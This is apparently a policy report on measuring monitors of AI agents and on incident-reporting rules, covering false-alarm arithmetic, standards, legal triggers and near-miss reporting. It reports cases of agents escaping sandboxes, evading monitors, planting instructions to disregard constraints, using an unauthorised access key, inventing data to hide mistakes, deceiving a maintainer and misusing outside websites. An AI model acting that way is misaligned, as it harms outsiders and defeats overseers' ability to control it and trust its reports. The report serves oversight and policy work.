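Someone must also decide in advance who may stop a run and on what evidence. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. The decision can also concern a whole training run rather than a single agent. OpenAI counts its monitors' flags across the steps of a training run and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause the training.

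### When misbehaviour is rare, most flags are false

If a monitor catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary ones, its usefulness depends on what share of runs are bad.

Let *p* be the prevalence, meaning the share of all runs in which the agent goes out of bounds. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of those bad runs that the monitor flags, and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of ordinary runs that it flags. Real flags then make up *dp* of all runs and false flags make up *f*(1 − *p*), so the share of flags that are real is

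*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

AISI had 10 bad runs among 122. If *d* = 90% and *f* = 10% (illustrative rates, not measurements of any product), the monitor would flag 9 of the 10 bad runs and about 11 of the 112 ordinary ones, so about 45% of its flags would be real. If a company had 10 bad runs among 100,000, the same monitor would again flag 9 of them, but it would also flag 9,999 ordinary runs, and only about 0.09% of its flags would be real.

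The table adds the reviewers' time, at 15 minutes per flag, and shows what happens in the large company if the false alarm rate falls.

| Runs | Bad runs | False alarm rate | Real flags | False flags | Share real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | 10 | 10% | 9 | 11 | 45% | 5 hours |
| 100,000 | 10 | 10% | 9 | 9,999 | 0.09% | 2,500 hours |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 27 hours |
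| 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 5 hours |

The 2,500 hours are about a year and a half of one person's work to find nine cases. Fifteen minutes is also a low estimate for complicated runs. AISI's runs averaged about 1,700 messages, so reading an average run at ten seconds a message would take nearly five hours.

A higher detection rate would hardly help these reviewers. If the monitor caught all 10 bad runs, the share of flags that are real would rise only from 0.09% to 0.10%. Their workload depends mainly on the false alarm rate. For half of all flags to be real, *f* must equal *dp*/(1 − *p*), which here is about 0.009%, or roughly one false alarm in 11,000 ordinary runs. Operators can usually lower the false alarm rate by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more bad runs.

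Reviewers often fail to recognise a real case, although the arithmetic assumes that they do. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human reviewers flagged 30 of 55 bad records and 17 of 49 ordinary ones. At those rates, if 1% of records were bad, only 1.6% of flagged records would be bad.

A second monitor can check the first one's flags before a person sees them, as in Anthropic's broad scan of its old transcripts. If the second monitor had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the large company's 9,999 false flags to about 1,000. It would also discard about one of the nine real ones on average, so the pair would catch 81% of bad runs. Assuming independence is optimistic, because two similar language models will probably misjudge many of the same transcripts, and then the second check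 adds little.

A monitor can be useful even if most of its flags are false. In the large company, a flagged run is still nine times as likely to be bad as one chosen at random. But if a company buys a monitor because it detects 90% of bad runs, without asking about its false alarms or how common bad runs are, its staff may stop reading the flags within a month.

### Why no method is a trusted standard yet

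UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published in December, describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. Monitoring is difficult partly because permitted and forbidden actions can look alike, as they often did in the hacking tests at Irregular and AISI. Adjusting a monitor's sensitivity cannot separate two actions that look the same in the data it receives, so the evaluator has to add information, such as a list of the addresses that belong to the exercise.

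Confirmed cases are also scarce, which makes any measured detection rate uncertain. If a monitor flagged 9 of AISI's 10 bad runs, its estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 98%. Looking for missed cases in ordinary use is even slower. In the example of 100,000 runs, one bad run would remain among some 90,000 unflagged runs. Reading 1,000 of those at random would give about a 1% chance of finding it.

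Test set-ups also differ, and small differences can affect the results. In the second strand of the joint exercise, led by UK AISI, several institutes ran two models on two public sets of hacking tasks and varied the settings. Making outputs more random reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. One model gave up quickly, while the other persisted until it hit its limits. Faults in the virtual machines affected 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed. Such differences probably affect tests of monitors too. An agent that persists in a broken environment has more opportunity to go out of bounds than one that gives up, so two monitors tested on nominally the same task may face different behaviour.

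Developers mostly assess their own monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that monitors are now the main way of overseeing agents working inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, the published assessments contain too little information for outsiders to judge how effective this monitoring is.

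### What existing documents settle and leave open

NIST AI 800-4, the report by Rao and colleagues, is the broadest survey of the problem. Of its three workshops, one brought together 33 federal staff, another 26 outside specialists and the third 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. The researchers sorted what they heard and read into six categories of monitoring:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
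- operations, or whether the service stays up;
- human factors, or how people and the system affect each other;
- security against attacks and misuse;
- compliance with laws and rules;
- large-scale impacts on society.

None of the six categories clearly covers an agent that goes out of bounds on its own. The security category comes closest because it includes deceptive behaviour, but its definition concerns attacks and misuse by people. A company could therefore monitor all six categories without watching for the behaviour in this report. NIST AI 800-4 also covers only systems in use, whereas the best-documented incidents of 2026 happened in tests.

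Its main value is a clear list of what is missing. Labelled examples of correct and incorrect behaviour are often late, costly or unavailable, and there are no agreed thresholds for how far an agent may depart from normal before somebody acts. As the number of agents grows, people may not be able to keep up with reviewing them live. The participants left basic questions unanswered, including who should monitor, what they should monitor, how often, and how to combine automated and human checks.

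The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, gives outside evaluators more practical advice in its *Best Practice* of July 2026. It tells them to keep complete logs, read transcripts, label each version of a test and report uncertainty. If they use a language model to scan transcripts, they should compare its output with human labels on a representative sample. That comparison is close to what a monitoring standard needs. However, the document expressly excludes evaluations of agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. It also excludes evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

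The Australian Government's criteria go further in one respect, because they bind public agencies. An addendum to its technical standard for AI requires agencies to monitor their agents continuously. The addendum says this may include checking that an agent stays within its permitted scope, for example that an agent barred from deleting emails, audit logs or datasets doesn't delete them. It recommends, but doesn't require, a "control tower" that shows all of an agency's agents in one place. The criteria set no error rates, test cases or detection times, so an agency could comply with a monitor that misses most bad runs.

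The documents agree that organisations should monitor agents, keep logs and check automated judgements against human ones. They do not establish how good a monitor has to be or how to measure that. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) describes work with industry on practices that could later inform formal standards. The institute does not seek to make them mandatory.

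### What a standard would have to fix

The difficulties so far point to six things that a standard for measuring monitors would have to specify.

Comparing monitors would need shared test cases, so that each monitor faces the same behaviour. These should be transcripts of runs in which an agent exceeded its permitted scope, with that scope, the tool calls and the network records attached. Some monitors read only one kind of signal, such as network records, and would be at a disadvantage if given only a transcript.

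A test of a monitor would need to match each bad run with similar ordinary runs. If all the bad runs came from hacking tests and all the ordinary ones from invoice processing, a monitor could score perfectly by flagging anything that resembled hacking. A fair match would be another run of the same exercise, with the same tools and of similar length, in which the agent kept to its target. The test would also need many ordinary runs, because a monitor would have to process about 30,000 of them without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is below 0.01%.

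A monitor's detection rate should be reported with its false alarm rate, since a monitor that flags every run detects everything. Both rates also need a unit, because some monitors judge whole runs and others judge single messages. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of messages and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 82% of ordinary runs as long as AISI's, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either figure. The monitor's version should be reported too, since an update to the underlying model may change both rates.

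Time to detection should run from the agent's first out-of-bounds action to the moment a person knows about it, because an unread alert doesn't help anyone. An average would hide the cases that matter most, so a report should also give the share of bad runs that someone stopped before the harmful action was complete.

A monitor's usefulness also depends on its coverage, the share of an organisation's agent activity that it checks. If a monitor covers 60% of bad runs and detects 90% of those, it can catch at most 54% of all bad runs. If reviewers then recognise 80% of the correct flags as real, the figure drops to 43%. GovAI recommends that companies publish their coverage, how long detection takes and what share of test cases reaches human review, which would let outsiders do this calculation themselves.

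The last requirement is that outsiders check the monitoring, and the first serious attempts have begun. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test the claims that its monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent operating beyond the developer's control, and can be trusted themselves. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports, one on whether misbehaviour would be detectable.

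The terms are decent but limited. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo also sells its own monitor, which gives it relevant expertise, but a standard shouldn't depend on assessors whose own monitors compete with the ones they assess.

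### Keeping a standard from going stale

A fixed test may soon be out of date. Rao and colleagues quote a warning by Manheim and others that "standards produced today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year". They also report that participants worried about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it. A vendor whose sales depend on a score will tune its monitor to the published cases, and the monitor may then do no better on other cases.

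Agents also change. OpenAI observes that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look plainly artificial to the next, so new runs of an old exercise gradually become less informative. Recorded transcripts avoid this problem because the behaviour in them has already happened, but they still become outdated, since a monitor that does well on them may not recognise misbehaviour by newer agents.

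The usual defence against tuning is to hold some cases back. The international network advises evaluators to split test items into separate parts, suggesting as a starting point 70–80% for adjusting the method and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final measurement. A standards body could publish the larger part of its cases for developers to practise on and keep the rest secret. A vendor would learn a little about the hidden cases from every score it received, so the body would have to replace cases regularly and limit how often anyone may take the test.

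Replacing cases means that this year's score can't be compared directly with last year's. Running a few monitors on both the old and the new version would show how much of a change in scores comes from the test itself. A standard's definitions of false alarm rate and detection time should last for many years, though its transcripts may need replacing every few months.

The objection is therefore a good reason to revise the cases but a poor reason to have no standard. Some evidence suggests that imperfect tests are still useful. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what an evaluator wants respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests did not accurately predict their behaviour. Yet the models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. This evidence is only suggestive here, because the study compared agents rather than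 monitors and OpenAI ran it on its own models.

OpenAI uses other AI agents to search for conditions under which a model misbehaves, and turns some of their findings into new tests. Such searches can produce many examples quickly, including ones too dangerous to wait for in real use, but they are biased towards the kinds of failure that the searching agents can come up with. Real incidents and near misses would correct for this bias if the organisations that found them shared them.

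## Deciding what to report, to whom and by when

Organisations that search hard for anomalous behaviour soon find more of it than they could usefully share. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done things that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Agents had escaped sandboxes, set up message boards, hijacked websites and tried to get round monitors. Some of these attempts failed, and most are not known to have caused real-world harm. The figure comes from unnamed sources, but simple arithmetic suggests it is plausible.

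### How so many episodes arise

The expected number of episodes is the number of runs multiplied by the share in which the agent misbehaves. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. At that rate, 500,000 runs would include 7,500 attempts, and 2 million would include 30,000. This rate is unusually high because the agent could not solve the task without escaping.

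Mills' sources say that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage amounts to tens of thousands of episodes. At the lower end, though, the percentage isn't small, since getting 20,000 episodes from 500,000 runs would require agents to misbehave in 4% of them. Either the companies run many more tests than that, or much of the total comes from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, as some of it does. With enough records, a very low rate is sufficient. For example, one episode per 10,000 transcripts would make about 48,000 across the 481 million that Anthropic scanned.

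One reviewer spending 15 minutes on each of 30,000 episodes would need 7,500 hours, or about four and a half years. Reading each run in full, at five hours per run, would take about 90 years. A government office that asked every developer to report every episode would have several times as much to review.

The total also depends on what counts as one episode. AISI's July tests could reasonably be counted as 19 incidents (one per action), 10 (one per run) or one (for the single account that AISI published). Two developers with identical agents could therefore report very different totals, so a rule for sorting episodes has to include a rule for grouping them.

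### Harm, broken limits or something new

Wei and Heim define an incident as an event that harmed someone or could have. They separate incidents from the conditions that precede them. Software that lets the invoice agent pay without approval is a hazard, and connecting that software to the live bank creates what they call a situation. An incident occurs only when the agent prepares a wrong payment.

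This definition includes most of what matters to outsiders, but almost any unauthorised command "could have caused harm" under slightly different conditions. Wei and Heim don't claim that the definition is ready for practical use.

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA instead counts an agent's significant, uninstructed breach of its operator's limits as a control incident, even if the limits were implicit or the breach harmed nobody. Harm makes the incident more severe. The guidance defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, whereas Wei and Heim define it as an event that nearly caused harm. So if an agent breaks out of its sandbox but touches nothing outside it, that is a control incident under the guidance, but at most a near miss under Wei and Heim's definition.

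A definition based on limits suits evaluators, who can see from the logs that an agent left its sandbox but may never learn what happened to an outsider's data. Its weak point is the word "significant". The agencies leave severity scores to future work and for now advise each organisation to set its own criteria. They wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to companies that use such agents.

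OpenAI's framework of 16 September 2026 has a different purpose, which is to decide what the public and other researchers should learn. According to IT-Online, the company gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety or mitigation. It disclosed six cases under the framework:

- An unreleased research model inserted unrelated instructions into summaries that it wrote to continue long tasks, including instructions to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
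- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes from the user, for example by inventing missing historical data.
- A model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county found an exposed access key online and used it without permission. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made them up.
- An unreleased model correctly answered a question about lakes, then uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite a web page as its source.
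- Models in separate training tasks used an internal software repository as a message board while they searched for missing files.
- Agents working together shared files through public hosting websites, although their instructions said to use only local files.

None of these cases appears to involve injury or large-scale damage, so the laws described below would probably not cover any of the six. Other developers can still learn from the cases. For example, a company whose agents also write summaries for themselves can now check those summaries for hidden instructions.

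But novelty is a poor basis for counting incidents. If agents at ten companies upload private files to public websites, the tenth case is no longer novel, but it shows that the problem is widespread. OpenAI also applies the criteria to itself. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that the company did not consider its agents' unexpected activity on several US government websites to be a breach. The company may be right, but an outsider can't tell from the label. OpenAI says it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

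Another possibility is to score each case. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It grades each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope and by what it did to avoid detection. In 25 of them, the agent did both. These grades could help a reviewer decide what to read first, since an agent that conceals a small transgression may deserve more attention than one that openly makes a larger mistake.

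### Which incidents need other countries' help

Most incidents that need a report do not need an international response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for identifying those that do. An assessor applies the criteria in order and reaches one of three results: "escalate" if countries must coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, and "discard" if no international response is needed.

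The assessor first asks whether AI was a causal factor and whether the event is of an excluded kind, such as military use. The assessor then immediately escalates three kinds of event, even without confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the developer's loss of control. The assessor groups any other event with earlier incidents that have the same root cause. The remaining criteria are the type and severity of harm, its spread across borders, whether it is reversible, and whether a near miss revealed a weakness that others share.

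The researchers applied the criteria to ten cases and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". Clustering changed the outcome for non-consensual sexual deepfakes, because a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, while millions might rate 4 or 5. The results for near misses are less reassuring. An alleged ricin plot, which the researchers describe as a near miss, was classified as "discard", and a case of strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent only as "alert".

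Ten cases that the framework's own designers chose and assessed can expose weaknesses in it, but they can't show how often it would be right. The explanation of why criteria fail is probably more useful. A threshold works only if people have agreed how to measure the harm and someone has the data to measure it. For example, a developer can't apply a rule based on how many people an agent affected if it has data only from its own servers.

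### What the laws require

The main AI laws mostly require developers to report an incident only once it has caused harm. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or an infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report such incidents without undue delay.

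The Act's code of practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Article 73 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents, but the EU has postponed its rules for those systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

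California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used in training, to report "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if either results in death or injury. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that only one trigger, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, does not require confirmed harm. Even that trigger is narrow, because the deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

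| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Applies now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Yes, since January 2026 |
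| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| US cyber reporting law (CIRCIA) | Covered operators of critical infrastructure | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after a payment | CISA | Not yet |

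Illinois's SB 315 may also apply to developers active in that state. The federal cyber law in the last row dates from 2022, but according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, the White House was still reviewing the rule that would implement it as of 11 November 2026. The rule would require covered organisations to report attacks on them, whatever the origin. A power company might therefore have to report a break-in by an AI agent within three days, even if it didn't know an agent was responsible.

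Gomez and colleagues argue that some legal triggers for reporting are too vague for a developer to tell whether an incident meets them, while others are set too high. The EU definition, for example, doesn't say how serious a "serious harm" to health must be. California's triggers are precise but would miss a wide range of incidents, including a breach that affected 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm. EU rules for banks and other financial firms are somewhere in between, with several measurable thresholds that include more than 100,000 clients affected, disruption for more than 24 hours, and a cost above €100,000.

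Harm usually provides a clear fact to report, which is a good reason to wait for it, but the developer may never learn of it. If someone steals a model's weights and uses them in an attack a year later, the developer will know about the theft but perhaps not about the attack. Health authorities don't wait in comparable cases. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even one case of smallpox.

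### Demands from Washington

In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force, told AI developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It was responding to Anthropic's discovery that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised.

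The task force's statement sounds like a legal duty. It says that notification and repair are not optional, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But RMF24 notes that the statement names no penalties. The task force also made its demand before it had a process for receiving reports. Until that process exists, a cautious developer might report everything, while a less cautious one might report only what it expects to become public.

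The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary but much more specific about recipients. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a summary by lawyers, sets out its three reporting practices:

- **Affected parties.** The organisation notifies everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target. It shares timelines and transcripts with those who have to respond.
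- **Government.** It meets its legal duties before making voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA. The voluntary reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, since a list of compromised systems would leave that out.
- **The public.** It publishes information when and where the rules require this, on the timelines they set.

Telling affected parties promptly has the most immediate value, while they can still change passwords or remove malicious code. It also requires the least agreement about definitions, because a company needs to know that an agent has entered its database whether or not lawyers would call that a control incident.

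Voluntary guidance can also gain legal force indirectly. The lawyers expect the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A developer that ignored the guidance might therefore have to justify that decision in court.

### When the clock starts

Most legal deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident or decides that one has occurred, so they do not limit how long that takes. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the July false tip to the Philadelphia police only in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Nearly all of it came before detection, so a 15-day deadline running from discovery would probably not have shortened it.

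A deadline that runs from detection can favour a developer that avoids looking. Suppose one company searches its transcripts every week and another once a year. The first will have many deadlines to meet and may miss some, while the second can report a ten-month-old incident on time. Starting the clock when the agent acted would not solve this, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. A better remedy would be to require a minimum level of monitoring alongside the deadline, and to make each report state when the event happened, when the developer detected it and when it told those affected. Readers could then see slow detection as well as slow notification.

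The laws also place the duty on the developer, which may not be the first to know. AISI discovered what Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had done in its tests, and Irregular held the logs of tests on several developers' models. A developer can report such events only after the evaluator tells it. NIST heard from more than 400 participants at a workshop in May. In November, its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to be done. Contracts could settle part of this sooner, for example by giving an evaluator 24 hours to inform the developer and specifying which of them notifies outsiders.

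### Three events under the same rules

The table shows how the definitions and laws differ when applied to three cases. Two are real: the attack on Hugging Face, and the malicious code that an agent submitted during AISI's tests and the maintainer rejected. In the third, which is hypothetical, an agent under test tries to connect to an outside server, the firewall blocks the connection, and the agent returns to its task.

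| Definition or law | Hugging Face breach | AISI's rejected code | Blocked attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim | Incident, with harm | Incident, as a near miss | Near miss only if the connection could have caused harm |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Control incident | Control incident | Probably a control near miss |
| OpenAI's criteria | Yes, as a new mechanism | Probably, if the model were OpenAI's | Only if it revealed something new |
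| Gomez and colleagues | Escalate if it counts as loss of the developer's control | Probably alert | Discard, unless others share the weakness |
| EU AI Act and code | OpenAI notified EU authorities | Probably no duty | No duty |
| California, SB 53 | Below the threshold, according to state officials | Probably no duty | No duty |

Only two entries, both from GovAI, record what somebody did or decided. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified EU authorities about it. The other entries apply the published wording to the facts, and a lawyer could dispute several of them.

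The two outcomes for Hugging Face are compatible because the code of practice has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches and California's law does not. An attack by several hundred agents on another company fits that category fairly well. If it applied, and the reporting period began when OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July to report. Under California's law, a breach that causes no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage has to qualify under the narrow provision on deceiving the developer.

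The definitions differ most on AISI's case. Eurasia Review notes that investigators found no resulting real-world harm, so rules based on harm mostly don't cover it. Yet the agent had invented people and lied to a maintainer, whose caution prevented the harm. If he had accepted the code, the rules might have applied, even though the agent's conduct up to that point would have been the same. A reporting system meant to reveal what agents do should not depend so heavily on how alert their targets are. The deception provision in California's law doesn't cover the case either, because it concerns deception of the developer and this agent deceived outsiders.

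No mandatory system should probably require a report of the blocked attempt if it happens only once. If it happens 4,000 times in a month, or if agents begin trying it after an update meant to make them safer, somebody outside the company ought to know. None of the laws in the table requires a report of such a pattern.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's policy brief of September 2026 addresses lawmakers in the EU and the US states. It recommends that they:

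1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of tracing an action to a particular agent;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. encourage candid, early reports by piloting safe harbours, which are legal promises not to use a good-faith report against whoever made it;
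7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure that the whole industry receives the lessons.

Extending the rules to training and evaluation seems the easiest of these to defend. Most of the well-documented incidents of 2026 happened in tests, and an agent that enters an outsider's database causes the same loss whether or not its model is on sale. Tracing and data preservation are also hard to oppose in principle, because a report is little use if nobody can tell which agent acted. But they cost money, and National Law Review warns that keeping more records may conflict with a company's privacy obligations and its rules on deleting data.

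The last recommendation would fix a weakness that the Hugging Face case exposed. GovAI says that OpenAI's notice to the EU did not require anyone to commission an independent investigation or routinely share the lessons with other developers. A developer can therefore comply fully without its competitors learning anything from the incident.

### Should reporting near misses be compulsory?

The best argument for including near misses is that they happen much more often than serious incidents, which are rare. One accident reveals one combination of failures, but a hundred close calls can show which safeguard keeps failing and which one usually prevents harm. AISI's account of the rejected code gave other evaluators reason to reconsider open internet access before one of their own agents succeeded. In the tests by Gomez and colleagues, the near-miss criterion identified a security hole that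 exposed an agent platform's database and had caused only minor harm but could have caused much more.

Voluntary reporting would capture some close calls, but probably those of companies that are already careful. A company with frequent close calls could teach others the most, but it also has the most to lose by reporting first. A legal duty to report would reduce that disadvantage, because its competitors would have to report too.

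Some people who want a reporting system do not want this duty. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that campaigns for a national incident database, proposes mandatory reports for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction. Reports of near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, is more sceptical, warning that sweeping requirements would burden developers and could produce information of little use. He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

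Thierer made that point in December 2025, and it is stronger now that people have reported tens of thousands of episodes. If an office received 30,000 reports a year and spent one hour on each, it would need about 18 full-time staff just to read them, and important cases could easily get lost.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by grouping events by cause before they report them. OpenAI described its 27 altered summaries as one case, and nobody would have learned more from 27 separate reports. If reports covered 27 events on average, the 30,000 reports would fall to about 1,100, though real groups will vary widely in size. A developer could hide a serious event in a large group of trivial ones, so each report should describe its worst event and state how many events it covers.

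Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance for behaviour that never stops completely, and monitoring against it. Banks, for example, expect some fraud losses every month and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set level. A developer could likewise report how often its agents try to leave their sandboxes, and send a full report only when the rate, severity or distribution of attempts changes abnormally. A rise from one attempt in 10,000 comparable runs to one in 1,000 would warrant a full report, even if the firewall had stopped every attempt. The researchers designed this approach for gradual harms across large populations, such as psychological harm from chatbots, and nobody has tested it on agents. The monitoring would also have to stay consistent, because a better monitor alone can make the rate appear to rise.

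Vague triggers are a more stubborn difficulty. Phrases such as "reasonably foreseeable risk" invite one company's lawyers to report everything and another's to report nothing. The financial rules suggest a way out, which is to define near misses by facts that a developer can find in its logs. A list for agents might include:

- contact with an outside system during a test that was meant to be offline;
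- use of a login credential that nobody had given the agent;
- disabling or evading a monitor;
- concealing an action from the operator.

Such a list would miss unforeseen behaviour, so it would need regular revision and a voluntary reporting channel alongside it. It would still have covered Anthropic's four incidents, without requiring anyone to estimate how much harm might have followed. The list would need another item, such as deceiving a person outside the test, to cover AISI's rejected code, because AISI permitted internet access.

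Cost also matters, especially for small developers and research teams, and Eurasia Review suggests common templates and shared testing facilities to reduce it. A short template could cover the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond the assignment, the evidence for this, how the behaviour was detected and stopped, the effect on others, and the conditions under which work resumed. The article also recommends separating the agent's observed actions from guesses about its intentions. Anthropic's experience with its first explanation of its own incidents supports this advice.

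With those limits, compulsory near-miss reporting looks workable and worth trying. Developers would have to send full reports on a short list of observable events and periodic counts of the rest, and they could report anything else voluntarily. A duty to report everything that might have gone wrong would probably fail in the way Thierer fears.

Legal exposure remains the hardest objection to reporting. As Hoefer observes, a candid report may state what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need that information, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use it to establish what the company knew. Records of near misses can add to the exposure because, if harm follows later, they can serve as proof that the company had been warned.

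Jeanmarie replies that good reporting reduces the risk of litigation, because a company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and a record of learning from incidents is evidence of that. This is persuasive for a company that fixed the problem, but offers little reassurance to one that reported a weakness and suffered a serious incident days later, before it had finished the repair. The company's lawyers will edit the report with the second case in mind.

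Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine deters people from reporting candidly. They suggest that the two goals may need separate systems. GovAI's proposed pilots of safe harbours would test one way of protecting candid reports. The White House task force may be moving in a similar direction. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an unconfirmed account by a software vendor, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such a limit would not stop victims from suing, and it should not stop them from learning what happened, so any protection has to limit how a report can be used but not hide the incident itself.

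## Receiving reports in confidence

Since 1976, the US has limited how air-safety reports can be used. Pilots who report a mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) send it to the space agency NASA, and the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), promises not to use the report to punish anyone. In August 2026, a group of technology companies proposed an exchange for AI incidents modelled on ASRS, but they had no such promise to offer.

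### A warning that stayed inside one airline

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington when its crew misunderstood an ambiguous message from air traffic control. They descended too soon and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. According to Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, investigators found that a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same instruction six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. That airline quickly warned its own crews, but other airlines did not hear about it.

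The first airline had met its duty to tell its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. An AI evaluator is in a similar position if it finds that the fictional company in one of its exercises shares a name with a real one. It can rename the company and carry on, while other evaluators' agents go on attacking real businesses because of the same kind of name clash.

After the crash, the FAA and NASA agreed on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began operating on 15 April 1976. Its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*, describes it as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. AOPA, an association of US aircraft owners and pilots, recounts that James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, insisted on strong immunity for reporters despite a "significant bureaucratic battle" inside the agency, because he wanted people to talk.

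A pilot who reported to the FAA would be confessing to the body that can suspend her licence. NASA has no such power, and it already had researchers who studied human error in aviation. According to AVweb's *ASRS*, the FAA pays for most of the reporting system and administers the immunity, while NASA sets policy largely outside the FAA's influence. NASA also pays for the system's director itself, which NASA (2017) presents as a way to assure independence.

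### One report's path through ASRS

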